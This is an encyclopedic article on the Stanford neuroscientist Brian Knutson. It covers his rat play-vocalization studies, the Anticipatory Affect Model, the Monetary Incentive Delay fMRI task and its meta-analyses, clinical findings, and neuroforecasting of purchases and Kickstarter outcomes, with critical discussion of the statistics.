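# Brian Knutson: reward anticipation, neuroforecasting and an essay on self-interested robots

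## Training, career and the study of anticipatory affect

Brian Knutson is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Stanford University. He studies how the brain produces emotion and how emotion influences people's choices. Most of his work concerns the few seconds before an outcome, when a person expects something good or bad. His best-known tool is the Monetary Incentive Delay task, a game in which people in a brain scanner wait to win or lose money. He and his colleagues have also used brain scans of small groups to forecast the behavior of much larger markets.

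Knutson occasionally writes for a wider public, mostly for Edge, a website that for years asked many scientists and writers an annual question. In 2015 the question was about machines that think, and he answered with a short essay called "The robot with a hidden agenda". The topic is related to his research, since he thinks the brain circuits he studies serve to get an animal to act in its own interest. Someone with that view would naturally wonder whether a machine could have interests of its own or only those of its maker.

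### Education and posts

Knutson graduated from Trinity University in 1989 with bachelor's degrees in psychology and comparative religion. Daniel Wegner, who became known for asking people not to think of a white bear, advised his psychology thesis on distraction and thought suppression. Knutson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 1993 Stanford doctorate under the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema. In his dissertation, on the links between facial expression and interpersonal traits, he studied emotion as something one person reads in another's face.

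Knutson turned to the brain between 1993 and 1996, during a postdoctoral fellowship in emotion research. At the University of California, San Francisco, he worked with Paul Ekman, the leading authority on facial expressions of emotion, and the psychiatrist Owen Wolkowitz. At Bowling Green State University in Ohio, he worked with Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals. Papers from this period examined how serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, affects social behavior in people and rats. In one, from 1997, a drug acting on serotonin made people more affiliative. Others examined how the antidepressant fluoxetine, or a loss of serotonin, affected play in young rats.

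From 1996 to 2001 Knutson was a research fellow at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, where he worked with Daniel Hommer and Markku Linnoila and began to scan people as they waited for money. Stanford hired him as an assistant professor in 2001 and made him a full professor in 2016.

His Stanford laboratory is the Symbiotic Project on Affective Neuroscience, or SPAN lab. Edge's short biography, *Brian Knutson*, lists the lab's methods as people's own reports of their feelings, facial and other nonverbal behaviour, comparisons between species, drugs, and brain imaging. On his homepage, Knutson says the aim is to find the neural basis of emotion and work out what it implies for decisions and mental illness.

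Economists and finance researchers have noticed this work as much as psychologists have. Knutson won the Neurofinance Prize of the P & K Pühringer Foundation in 2015. In 2017 he was president of the Society for Neuroeconomics, whose members study economic choice through the brain. The University of Amsterdam gave him its honorary Frijda Chair in Cognitive Science in 2018, and he is a 2026 fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

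### Rats that call before they play

Panksepp coined the term "affective neuroscience" for the study of emotion through the brain circuits that produce it. *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play* (2010), an interview with him, traces his interest to his 1969 dissertation on how electrical stimulation of the brain affects aggression. He held that the basic circuits for emotion lie below the cortex and that all mammals share them. If so, studying rats can teach us something about human feeling. Rats can't report their feelings, so the programme needed a behaviour that varies with them.

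Rats make ultrasonic calls, inaudible to people, that may indicate how they feel. *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations* describes the two main kinds. The "22-kHz" calls lie between about 18 and 35 kHz and last 0.3 to 3.4 seconds. The "50-kHz" calls lie between about 35 and 72 kHz and last only 30 to 50 milliseconds. According to *Laughing Rats?* (2010), rats make the long, low calls when they are afraid or have lost a fight, and make the short chirps at high rates when they are in company they want.

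Knutson, Burgdorf and Panksepp were the first to document the chirps during play, in *Anticipation of play elicits high-frequency ultrasonic vocalizations in young rats* (1998). They recorded short calls at around 55 kHz from juvenile rats in rough-and-tumble play. The calls accompanied and predicted the moves rats use to seek out play. Knutson's 2025 recollection in *Behavioural Brain Research* is titled "How we stumbled upon the rat play vocalizations", so luck evidently played a part in the discovery.

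Wrestling is vigorous, so the chirps could still have been a by-product of exertion. To test this, the researchers put a screen between pairs of rats, which stopped the wrestling. Rats that had never played chirped less behind the screen than playing rats did. After a single play session had taught them that they could play with another rat, they chirped more behind the screen than rats that were actually playing.

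In further tests, a rat on its own called more in a chamber where it had played than in an equally familiar one where it had not. Rats that had gone without play also called more. A bright light, which rouses rats but which they dislike, made them call less. The calls therefore seemed to track only pleasant or hopeful arousal, which matters a good deal for the theory Knutson later built. If they had tracked arousal of any kind, the light should have increased them.

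Play is a complicated reward, so the group went on to simpler ones. In *Anticipation of rewarding electrical brain stimulation evokes ultrasonic vocalization in rats* (2000), Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp stimulated rats' brains directly, targeting the lateral hypothalamus and the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of midbrain cells that makes dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large role in reward and motivation. When the stimulation came every 20 seconds, the rats chirped more as it approached. In a second pair of experiments, the rats could stimulate themselves, and they chirped at cues that signaled the opportunity.

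In 2001 the same three researchers injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, directly into the nucleus accumbens of rats. This small structure deep in the brain is one of the main targets of the midbrain's dopamine cells. The rats called more at higher doses. Knutson was already scanning people by then, and in the same year he and other colleagues reported that the human nucleus accumbens becomes more active when people expect to win money.

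All these results could be correct and the calls may still be messages rather than expressions of feeling. *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations* notes that chirps of varying pitch draw other rats closer, as an invitation would. A rat separated from a known playmate by a screen has good reason to send one. Even the lone rat in the play chamber could be calling for a partner that has not arrived.

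The experiments with drugs and electrodes are the best evidence that the calls are not just invitations to other rats, because the reward there involves no other rat. Besides, a call can carry a message and express a state at once, as human laughter does. Burgdorf, Kroes and colleagues, in *Ultrasonic Vocalizations of Rats (Rattus norvegicus) During Mating, Play, and Aggression*, found that chirps of varying pitch were associated with approach behaviour and with how rewarding the encounter was, while chirps at a constant pitch were not. A count of all calls near 50 kHz is therefore a crude measure, and researchers still have no settled way to sort the calls, as *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus* points out.

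How much this matters depends on what the calls are meant to show. *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003), from Panksepp's side of the collaboration, offers a dozen reasons to suspect that the chirps are related to the joyful laughter of children at play. Knutson uses the calls more modestly, as a marker of the excited expectation that accompanies approach. The screen experiment supports that use fairly directly, but it provides much less evidence about whether the rat enjoys anything.

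### The Anticipatory Affect Model

To make the same claim about people, Knutson needed a vocabulary for human feeling, and psychology already had one. "Affect" is the feeling side of emotion. In the 1890s Wilhelm Wundt, the first experimental psychologist, proposed that all feelings vary along a few dimensions. *Toward a Deep Science of Affect and Motivation* (Knutson and Srirangarajan, 2019) reviews the century of research that followed. Two independent dimensions, valence (from bad to good) and arousal (from calm to excited), account for over half of the shared variation in people's responses to emotional words, faces, sounds, smells or tastes.

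Picture these as a map, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Excitement is then at the top right, anxiety at the top left and contentment at the bottom right. In the 1980s several psychologists suggested turning the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them runs up through excitement and the other up through anxiety. The first new axis is called positive arousal (energy, excitement, confidence) and the second negative arousal (tension, anxiety, irritability). With *v* for valence and *a* for arousal, both measured from a neutral midpoint, the turn amounts to this:

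positive arousal = (*a* + *v*) / √2

negative arousal = (*a* − *v*) / √2

Someone who is excited (*v* = 1, *a* = 1) has a positive arousal of about 1.4 and a negative arousal of zero. For someone who is anxious (*v* = −1, *a* = 1), the two values swap. Someone who is keyed up but feels neither good nor bad (*v* = 0, *a* = 1) scores about 0.7 on both.

The new axes describe the same map as the old ones. The reason to prefer them is a claim about behaviour: arousal gets an animal moving, and valence determines whether it moves toward a thing or away from it, so a scale that combines the two should predict action better than either one alone. This is the core of the Anticipatory Affect Model, which Knutson and Stephanie Greer set out in 2008. In the model, positive arousal, negative arousal or both rise before an uncertain outcome. Positive arousal promotes approach, and negative arousal promotes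 avoidance.

Earlier theories had already given feelings a role in risky choice. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara and colleagues argued that bodily arousal steers people away from bad gambles, and in 2001 George Loewenstein and colleagues argued that feelings about a risk can also lead people astray. Knutson and Srirangarajan object that such theories usually invoke arousal in general. Someone whose heart is pounding at the roulette table could be about to bet or about to leave. A theory based on arousal alone can't help predict what the keyed-up person in the example above, with 0.7 on both scales, will do, whereas the newer model at least specifies what else to measure.

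Anger is harder for the model to explain. It feels bad and is highly arousing, so it counts as negative arousal (Knutson and Srirangarajan's own list includes irritability), yet angry people often approach whatever made them angry. One could answer that an attack also offers something the attacker wants. The rat data give this a little support, since Burgdorf and colleagues found that chirps of varying pitch accompanied approach during aggression as well as during play and mating. But if every approach counts as a sign of hidden positive arousal, the model can't be proved wrong. Testing it requires a measure of feeling that doesn't depend on the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

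Psychologists distinguish anticipatory affect from anticipated affect. *Anticipated* affect is a prediction about how one will feel after an outcome, while *anticipatory* affect is what one feels while waiting for it. Suppose you have applied for a job. The day before you hear back, you might calmly predict that a rejection would sting for an afternoon and that the job would please you for months. Those predictions are anticipated affect. The lurch in your stomach when the phone rings is anticipatory affect. The two can differ, so someone who expects to get over a rejection by dinner may still be too tense to answer the phone.

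The feeling in the example is conscious, but the model does not require it to be. Knutson and Srirangarajan point out that researchers can assess valence and arousal from facial expressions, heart rate and skin conductance as well as from self-reports. They infer that affect can alter perception and behaviour without awareness. This makes it easier to apply one theory to both rats and humans, but it also stretches the word "affect" beyond what most people mean by a feeling.

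### From feelings to brain circuits

Knutson calls his general strategy "deep science". A deep project picks out a few components at neighbouring levels and tries to show how they connect, from brain chemistry through brain regions and feelings to behaviour. A "broad" project instead maps everything at one level, such as every connection between a worm's neurons. Knutson and Srirangarajan adapt the scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the procedure that achieves it and the machinery that runs the procedure. Many of Marr's readers took this as permission to study goals and procedures first and leave the machinery for later. Knutson and Srirangarajan would rather start with the machinery, arguing that nature constrains it, whereas only imagination limits the goals a theorist can propose.

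They also think that feeling has a different purpose from seeing. Vision has to identify objects correctly, whereas the circuits for affect have to weigh possible gains and losses fast enough for the animal to act in a way that helps it, or its kin, survive and reproduce. Accuracy matters in these circuits only as far as it serves that end. They call such a system a "hedonic sharpener", as opposed to an information processor. The idea that these circuits serve an interest, and do not simply represent the world, connects the laboratory work to the essay about robots.

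Animal research suggested which brain circuits might produce anticipatory affect. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will work to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, sometimes ignoring food, drink and sex to do so. Many of these spots lie along the path of the dopamine fibres that run from the ventral tegmental area up to the nucleus accumbens and on to the frontal cortex. Stimulation along this path makes an animal approach. Animals show avoidance when stimulated along another path, which runs down from the anterior insula, a region of folded cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, and the nearby amygdala to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

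Knutson's proposal for humans follows these two paths. Activity in the nucleus accumbens should accompany positive arousal and approach, and activity in the anterior insula should accompany negative arousal and avoidance. The second pairing is less consistent, because the insula also becomes more active when people expect to win money. Its activity may therefore reflect arousal in general as well as negative arousal.

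Testing this in people requires an instrument that can distinguish structures a few millimetres across, deep in the brain, and track their activity from second to second. Positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer, can locate deep activity but is too slow, while electrodes on the scalp are fast enough but cannot pinpoint activity at that depth. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which appeared in the early 1990s, was adequate in both precision and speed. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change because oxygen alters the magnetic properties of blood.

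fMRI therefore measures changes in blood, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of neurons, and it cannot detect dopamine. Knutson is making an inference when he interprets a signal from the nucleus accumbens as a trace of dopamine. Some of the best support again comes from rats. In a 2016 experiment, Emily Ferenczi, Knutson and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in the midbrain. This increased both approach behaviour and the fMRI signal in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The experiment shows that dopamine can raise the signal, but not that it causes every rise measured in a person waiting for money.

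## Reward anticipation and the Monetary Incentive Delay task

A fast scanner helps little unless the task separates events in time. In 1998 Koepp and colleagues used positron emission tomography to show that playing a video game releases dopamine in the striatum. But a player hopes for points, presses buttons and wins points within a few seconds, and the tracer measurement combines all of these. O'Doherty, Kringelbach and colleagues (2001) pointed out that such a scan can't show whether a change comes from the general state of playing for rewards, from expecting one or from getting one. Similarly, Knutson and Srirangarajan note that many studies comparing pleasant with unpleasant pictures could not rule out differences in what people saw, how they moved or how aroused they were.

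Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave a monkey a cue, made it wait, and then let it respond for food or juice. They found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire at the cue. Knutson adapted the procedure for people, using money as the reward. An experimenter can give any amount of money and can also take it away, whereas juice has no exact opposite.

### One trial, step by step

The result is the Monetary Incentive Delay (MID) task. In the version Knutson used in 2001, a trial takes six seconds and runs as follows:

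1. A shape appears for a quarter of a second. A circle means that the person can win money, a square that they can lose it, and a triangle that no money is at stake. One, two or three lines across the shape stand for $0.20, $1 or $5.
2. The person looks at a cross and waits for 2 to 2.5 seconds. This is the period of interest.
3. A white square, the target, flashes up for between 160 and 260 milliseconds.
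4. The person tries to press a button before the target disappears. A hit wins the money on a circle trial and prevents the loss on a square trial.
5. The screen shows the result and the running total.

Before the scan, researchers time each person's reactions in a practice session and choose target durations that should let that person succeed about 66% of the time. In many later versions, software adjusts the duration throughout the session. This gives quick and slow people the same odds of success, and a $5 cue differs from a $0.20 cue only in the amount.

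At those odds, a $5 gain cue has an expected value of 0.66 × $5 = $3.30. A $5 loss cue has an expected value of 0.34 × −$5 = −$1.70, because the person loses money only when they miss. The two cues are equally uncertain (both have a standard deviation of about $2.37), but the expected gain is about twice the expected loss. So even a brain region that weighted gains and losses equally, dollar for dollar, would respond less to the loss cue.

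The triangle trials also require a button press, so subtracting them from the money trials should remove the brain's response to seeing a shape and getting ready to move. People might still prepare harder for $5 than for nothing, but in the 2001 experiment their reaction times and hit rates didn't differ significantly between cues. Knutson and Srirangarajan also cite a 2004 experiment by Ramnani and colleagues, in which the nucleus accumbens responded to expected gains even when people didn't have to move.

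### The founding experiments

Knutson, Westdorp and colleagues (2000) tried a first version of the task on 12 men in *FMRI Visualization of Brain Activity during a Monetary Incentive Delay Task*. In one block, 20 of the 100 trials offered a chance to win a dollar. In another block, each man started with $20 and risked losing a dollar on 20 of the trials. A control block with the same pattern of cues but no money produced no significant activity in any region of interest in any of the men. With money at stake, the caudate and putamen (two large parts of the striatum) and the medial frontal cortex became more active, for both gains and losses.

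The nucleus accumbens showed no significant activity, although animal studies had pointed to it. Knutson and colleagues suggested that their statistical threshold was too strict for faint signals from deep in the brain. They also suspected that their analysis had missed a brief burst of activity because it had not isolated the waiting period. Explanations offered after a null result deserve some suspicion, but this one was easy to test.

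In 2001, Knutson, Adams and colleagues scanned four women and four men for *Anticipation of Increasing Monetary Reward Selectively Recruits Nucleus Accumbens*, analysing only the anticipation period. Participants reported more happiness at cues for larger gains and more unhappiness at cues for larger losses. The caudate responded to both $5 gains and $5 losses, whereas the accumbens responded significantly only to $5 gains. The researchers concluded that the caudate tracks the amount at stake, while the accumbens tracks the potential gain. Participants with a larger accumbens response to the $5 gain cue also reported feeling happier when they saw it, with a correlation of 0.74.

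With only eight people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.95. The corresponding correlation for the caudate was 0.55, which was not significant, but the sample is too small to distinguish 0.55 from 0.74.

The gains-only result has a less obvious weakness. Knutson and colleagues defined their accumbens region by its response to gains and then compared gains with losses inside it, which biases the comparison toward gains. Their separate maps for losses also showed no accumbens response, but failing to find one in eight people is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

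In *Dissociation of reward anticipation and outcome with event-related fMRI* (2001), Knutson and colleagues had nine volunteers press for money, press for nothing, or see the target and not press. Waiting for money activated the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum, which includes the accumbens), while winning it activated the ventromedial frontal cortex, low behind the forehead. Knutson had built the task to find this separation, but another experiment that year had a less clear-cut result. In *Functional imaging of neural responses to expectancy and experience of monetary gains* (2001), people saw three possible amounts and then received one. In the set with the highest amounts, accumbens activity rose with the amount they received.

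### Do losses count too?

Hundreds of studies followed. Jauhar, Fortea and colleagues (2021), in *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward*, pooled 45 studies of people anticipating money and 28 of people receiving it. The ventral striatum was active during anticipation, which is now well established, but also when the money arrived. The accumbens is therefore not purely an anticipation region, and the 2001 division between anticipation and delivery regions was too simple. Activity in the cortex did differ between the two phases, with the insula active during anticipation and the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex active on delivery.

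Jauhar and colleagues deliberately left out loss cues. Knutson and Greer (2008), in *Anticipatory affect*, pooled 12 studies of loss anticipation and found activity in the caudate and putamen but not in the accumbens, consistent with the 2001 result. Dugré, Dumais and colleagues (2018), in *Loss anticipation and outcome during the Monetary Incentive Delay Task*, pooled 35 studies with 699 healthy adults. They found a large area of activity that included the striatum and insula on both sides of the brain, and all 35 studies reported activity somewhere within it.

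Most meta-analyses of brain scans rely on the peaks that researchers choose to report, which leaves out null results. Wilson, Colizzi and colleagues (2018), in *The Neural Substrate of Reward Anticipation in Health*, therefore requested the complete brain maps behind 108 articles. They obtained 15 usable sets, covering 274 people for gains and 246 for losses. They also tried adding published peaks from other papers, but dropped them after seeing signs of bias. The striatum was active for both gains and losses, and a direct comparison found no significant difference there.

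The striatum is much bigger than the accumbens, though, so the 2001 claim could still be right. Wilson and colleagues name the accumbens among the striatal peaks for gains, but only the putamen and caudate for losses. Dugré and colleagues' method can't settle this, because it blurs each published peak over about 20 millimetres, and the accumbens region in the 2001 experiment would fit inside a cube 8 millimetres across.

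Studies that measure the accumbens or its immediate surroundings provide better evidence. In *Sex differences in the human reward system*, 44 people did the task. Their accumbens activity differed between gains and losses, but far more strongly between high and low stakes.

In *Altered Reward Processing and Sex Differences in Chronic Pain*, Baker, Ericksen and colleagues (2022) measured responses in small spherical regions of the ventral striatum. In arbitrary units relative to a neutral cue, healthy men's responses averaged 4.13 for a $5 gain cue and 2.78 for a $5 loss cue, while healthy women's averaged 2.12 and 1.53. A possible loss produced about 70% of the response to an equal gain. The claim that the ventral striatum responds only to possible gains was wrong, though it does seem to respond more to gains than to losses.

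### What the signal means

Evidence linking accumbens activity to dopamine is stronger than it was in 2001. Weinstein (2023), in *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, describes a study in which 14 young adults did the task while researchers measured their fMRI activity and dopamine release. The two measures correlated in the accumbens, but the correlation doesn't establish what the activity represents.

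One candidate is salience, meaning how much something matters, whether good or bad. Carter and colleagues (2009) used cues for gains and losses much like Knutson's. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* reports that activity rose for both kinds of cue in the accumbens and in the ventral tegmental area, where the dopamine cells are. People who responded strongly to gains also tended to respond strongly to losses.

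Cooper and Knutson had found something similar in 2008. In their experiment, some outcomes depended on a fast button press and others were certain whatever the person did. The accumbens responded to gains and losses alike when the outcome depended on the press, but more to gains when the outcome was certain. One possible explanation is that a loss cue in the ordinary task is partly good news, because the person has a chance to avoid the loss and succeeds two times out of three, whereas a certain loss offers no such chance.

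Some evidence suggests that the nucleus accumbens responds to unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones. *The bivalent side of the nucleus accumbens* describes a test of the idea that unpleasant things activate the accumbens only through relief when they end. People listened to pleasant and unpleasant sounds without having to learn anything or press a button. Accumbens activity rose at the start of both kinds of sound, before there was any relief. The same may not be true of waiting for a loss, which is different from hearing an unpleasant sound.

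Knutson replies that one needn't choose between valence and salience. He and Srirangarajan argue that accumbens activity correlates with positive arousal, which combines the two. Under the Anticipatory Affect Model's formula, a big gain cue scores 1.4 for positive arousal. A loss cue that is equally arousing but only mildly unpleasant (arousal *a* = 1, valence *v* = −0.3) scores about 0.5. The model can therefore accommodate some response to losses, provided that people find the loss cues more arousing than unpleasant.

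As with anger, this explanation needs an independent check on *v*, and people's ratings give Knutson reasonable support. People with larger accumbens responses to big gain cues report more positive arousal at those cues, but not more negative arousal. A stricter test would check whether people who find loss cues exciting also show accumbens responses to them.

*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* reports an experiment with 18 people in which value and salience each contributed separately to activity in the ventral striatum. One would expect this result if Knutson is right, but also if the same few millimetres contain some neurons that track value and others that track salience. fMRI can't easily distinguish these two possibilities.

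What looks like anticipation could also be a learning signal. A reward prediction error is the reward a person gets minus the reward they expected, and according to Jauhar and colleagues, about three quarters of midbrain dopamine neurons show bursts that fit such a signal. The expected reward on a $5 gain trial is $3.30, so a hit gives an error of +$1.70 and a miss gives −$3.30. The cue also produces an error, because the person didn't know beforehand which shape was coming. Averaged over all the cues in the 2001 version, a trial is worth about 25 cents, so a $5 gain cue gives an error of about +$3.05. In support of the learning explanation, *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* cites Knutson's finding that accumbens activity drops when an expected reward fails to arrive.

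But a prediction error at the cue should depend on the odds as well as the amount. A $5 cue is worth $4 if the chance of winning is 80%, and $1 if it is 20%. Knutson, Taylor and colleagues varied the amount and the odds in *Distributed Neural Representation of Expected Value* (2005). Accumbens activity followed the amount, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also followed the probability. These results are hard to explain if the accumbens signal is only a prediction error. They fit excitement better, since people get excited about the size of a jackpot without thinking much about the odds.

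The psychologist Kent Berridge makes a different distinction, between "wanting" and "liking". Wanting is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, and liking is the pleasure of having it. A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette and then barely enjoy it. The MID task looks like a measure of wanting, since the accumbens responds before there is anything to enjoy. The 2001 experiment made this less clear by asking people how "happy" the cues made them. Knutson's term "positive arousal" is closer to wanting than "happiness" is, but it still implies that the state feels good, which Berridge's account of wanting doesn't require.

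Work on rats shows that this is a substantive question. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, desire and an active kind of fear share dopamine mechanisms in the accumbens, and an experimenter can evoke either one depending on how far forward or back in the accumbens they intervene. If the human accumbens has a similar layout, a scanner with a resolution of about 4 millimetres will blend the two. "Positive arousal" would then describe the average of the region rather than its function.

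### From group averages to patients

Everything so far concerns averages over groups. A clinician needs a score for one person that comes out much the same next week, and a task can activate the accumbens in every group and still be bad at this. Part of the problem is arithmetic. The usual score is a difference, such as the response to a $5 cue minus the response to a neutral cue. Suppose both responses vary equally between people, each has reliability *R* (where 1 means perfectly repeatable), and they correlate with each other at *r*. Then:

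reliability of the difference = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With *R* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, the result is only 0.5. Subtraction removes much of what is stable about a person, such as blood vessels that react strongly to everything, but keeps the noise from both measurements. *Affective traits link to reliable neural markers of incentive anticipation* (2014), by Knutson and three colleagues, was more optimistic and linked some of these responses to lasting emotional traits.

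Multi-band scanning saves time by capturing several slices of the brain at once. In 2021 Knutson and four colleagues reported that it also makes reward responses harder to detect along the dopamine pathway to the accumbens. A weak response may therefore result from the scanner settings, and researchers should rule this out before they treat it as a symptom.

Psychiatric researchers have adopted the task. Dugré and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found weaker ventral striatal responses to expected rewards in people with schizophrenia and in people with addictions. Results for chronic pain conflicted. One group found weaker responses in a sample of men and women, and another found no difference in women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain.

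Baker and colleagues suspected that sex explained the conflict, and compared 40 people who had chronic back or neck pain with 50 who did not. Men with pain averaged 1.95 for a $5 gain cue, less than half the average for healthy men (4.13). Women with pain averaged 1.88, close to the average for healthy women (2.12). This would explain the earlier disagreement, but the test for a difference between the sexes was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), so the finding needs to be replicated. A single comparison also can't show whether pain dulls the response to rewards or a dull response makes pain more likely to persist.

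A study that follows people over time can at least establish the order of events. In *Blunted neurobehavioral loss anticipation predicts relapse to stimulant drug use* (2023), Knutson, with Mortazavi and MacNiven, found that a weaker response to possible losses, in both brain and behaviour, predicted a return to stimulants. This fits the Anticipatory Affect Model, in which negative arousal promotes avoidance, so someone who feels little apprehension about a loss would be less inclined to avoid an available drug. Knutson's group has also linked relapse to brain responses to drug cues (2018) and to the structure of a brain tract (2022).

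To see how much such a prediction would help a patient, suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients relapse and that a scan correctly classifies 70% of those who will and 70% of those who won't. Out of 100 patients, it would flag 35 of the 50 who go on to relapse and 15 of the 50 who don't. The risk of relapse, 50% before the scan, would then be 70% for a flagged patient and 30% for an unflagged one. A clinic could use this to decide whom to phone every week, but it could not responsibly discharge anyone on the basis of a scan, because 30% of unflagged patients would still relapse. The scan also wouldn't show which treatment to offer. A weak response to losses might lead to relapse, or it might be a by-product of years of heavy drug use and have no effect on relapse. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen the response in some patients and see whether fewer of them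 relapse.

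## Predicting purchases and forecasting markets from brain activity

Knutson has found that activity in the nucleus accumbens and anterior insula helps predict, on a scale of seconds, whether a person will take an offer. He also makes a bolder claim, that the brain activity of a few dozen people can forecast what thousands of strangers will do. In an October 2025 podcast, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *NeuroForecasting*, he uses "prediction" for a person's own choices and "forecasting" for other people's. The two claims need separate evidence, because a signal could predict every volunteer's choices perfectly and still not forecast other people's if the volunteers' tastes differed enough from theirs.

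### Investing and shopping in the scanner

Kuhnen and Knutson (2005), in *The Neural Basis of Financial Risk-Taking*, gave 19 people 200 choices each between two stocks and a bond. The bond always paid $1. The "good" stock gained $10 half the time, lost $10 a quarter of the time and otherwise paid nothing. The "bad" stock had the odds of gain and loss reversed. Participants knew these odds but not which stock was which, and had ten trials to work it out before the stocks were reshuffled. They kept a tenth of their earnings.

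The good stock is worth $2.50 a trial on average and the bad one −$2.50. If *p* is the probability that a given stock is the good one, then:

expected payment = 2.5*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2.5

This beats the bond's $1 only when *p* is above 0.7. Suppose that on the first trial stock T gains $10 and stock R pays nothing. A gain is twice as likely from the good stock, so *p* for T is 2/3, and the bond is still the better choice. If R had lost $10 instead, *p* would be 0.8 and T would be worth buying.

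This benchmark let Kuhnen and Knutson identify mistakes as well as choices. Buying a stock too early was a risk-seeking mistake, and holding the bond too long was a risk-aversion mistake. Doctoral students in finance, economics and accounting did not make significantly fewer mistakes of either kind than doctoral students in the humanities. After choosing the bond, people were more likely to switch to a stock when their accumbens activity was higher. After choosing a stock, they were more likely to switch to the bond when their insula activity was higher. Both patterns held even when switching was a mistake.

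The effects were small. The statistical models explained roughly 30% of the variation in choices, mostly through past results and uncertainty about the stocks. Brain activity contributed about one percentage point. In Stanford Magazine's *how the brain conducts risky business*, Knutson drew the much stronger conclusion that emotion "is essential to decisions". A correlation can't establish that, and the activity might have reflected a decision already made. Kuhnen and Knutson reply that accumbens activity should then have predicted every stock purchase, but it predicted only those that followed a bond. An experiment from 2008 provides better evidence. Knutson and Srirangarajan report that attractive pictures shown just before a gamble made people take more risks, partly by raising accumbens activity. So the activity probably influences choices, though it needn't be essential to them.

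In *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues studied shopping. Their 26 participants, aged 18 to 26, saw 80 products at a quarter of the retail price, including a 256 MB MP3 player for $16. Each trial showed a product for four seconds, added its price for another four, and then gave the participant four seconds to choose "yes" or "no". Participants had $20 to spend in each of two sessions, and one randomly chosen decision per session counted for real. They chose to buy about 30% of the products.

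The price appeared after the product, so the researchers could separate the reactions to each. Accumbens activity was already higher when people looked at products they later bought. Once the price appeared, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, rose with the size of the bargain (what the person would have paid minus the price). The right insula was less active before a purchase than before a refusal. These results fit an older idea in economics that shoppers weigh the pleasure of getting something against a "pain of paying". The insula result is the weakest evidence for this idea, because insula activity did not significantly track how overpriced a product seemed.

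Brain activity alone predicted purchases with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After the scan, participants also rated how much they wanted each product and what they would pay for it. On a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, these ratings scored 0.528 and brain activity scored 0.105. Combining them raised the score to 0.533, a statistically reliable but practically negligible improvement over the ratings alone. The comparison favors the ratings a little, since people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match, but asking customers is still a better way for a shop to predict what they will buy.

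The blogger Neurocritic (2007) complained that the paper listed many other active regions in its tables without discussing what they did. This matters because a researcher who can pick freely among dozens of regions will almost always find some that predict something. Knutson and colleagues can reasonably answer that they had derived their three regions from earlier work, that they found the expected activity in two separate sets of products, and that adding the other regions did not improve the predictions.

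### From a few dozen people to a market

Neuroforecasting means using brain activity from a small scanned group to forecast the choices of a much larger group outside the laboratory. Other researchers had already linked accumbens responses to songs with the songs' later popularity. Genevsky and Knutson (2015), in *Neural affective mechanisms predict market-level microlending*, then tested the idea on Kiva, a website where people make small loans to strangers. Volunteers in the scanner decided which loan appeals to support. Knutson recalls in the podcast that their decisions were only weakly related to how the appeals fared online, and that their accumbens activity predicted this better.

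*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) used 36 documentary film projects that had recently appeared on Kickstarter, where a project succeeds only if pledges reach its target. The outcomes were not yet known. Thirty people, with an average age of 23, lay in the scanner with $5 each to spend. They saw a picture from each project for two seconds and a description for six, then had four seconds to decide whether to fund it. One decision, drawn at random, was carried out with real money. On average, participants chose to fund 14 of the 36 films. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their targets.

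The accuracy of the forecasts depended on whose choice was at issue:

| Information used | The person's own choice | The Kickstarter outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus, for Kickstarter, the group's choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Asking people was by far the best way to predict their own choices, but it was nearly useless for forecasting Kickstarter outcomes. Medial prefrontal activity also predicted people's own choices but not Kickstarter outcomes. Only accumbens activity predicted both. A second group of 32 people, who saw another 36 projects, showed the same pattern.

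These percentages rest on very few films, however many people watch them. An accuracy of 59.1% amounts to about 21 correct forecasts out of 36, and random guessing would do at least that well one time in five. In the second group the selected regions reached 61.1%, but 22 of those 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have scored 61.1%. This comparison is fair unless the researchers balanced successes and failures before testing, as they did for individual choices. The separate regressions, which found a significant link between accumbens activity and funding in both groups, are better evidence than the accuracies.

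The type of picture also predicted success. In the first set of films, 83% of projects whose picture showed a face succeeded, compared with 17% of those showing a place and 50% of those showing mostly text. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing at random for text, would have been right about 72% of the time, more often than the whole-brain model. This rule is based on the same results it predicts, and accumbens activity was still related to success after Genevsky and colleagues controlled for the type of picture. But a fair test of a brain scan should compare it with everything a sensible person could learn from looking at the advertisement, as well as with the choices of 30 students.

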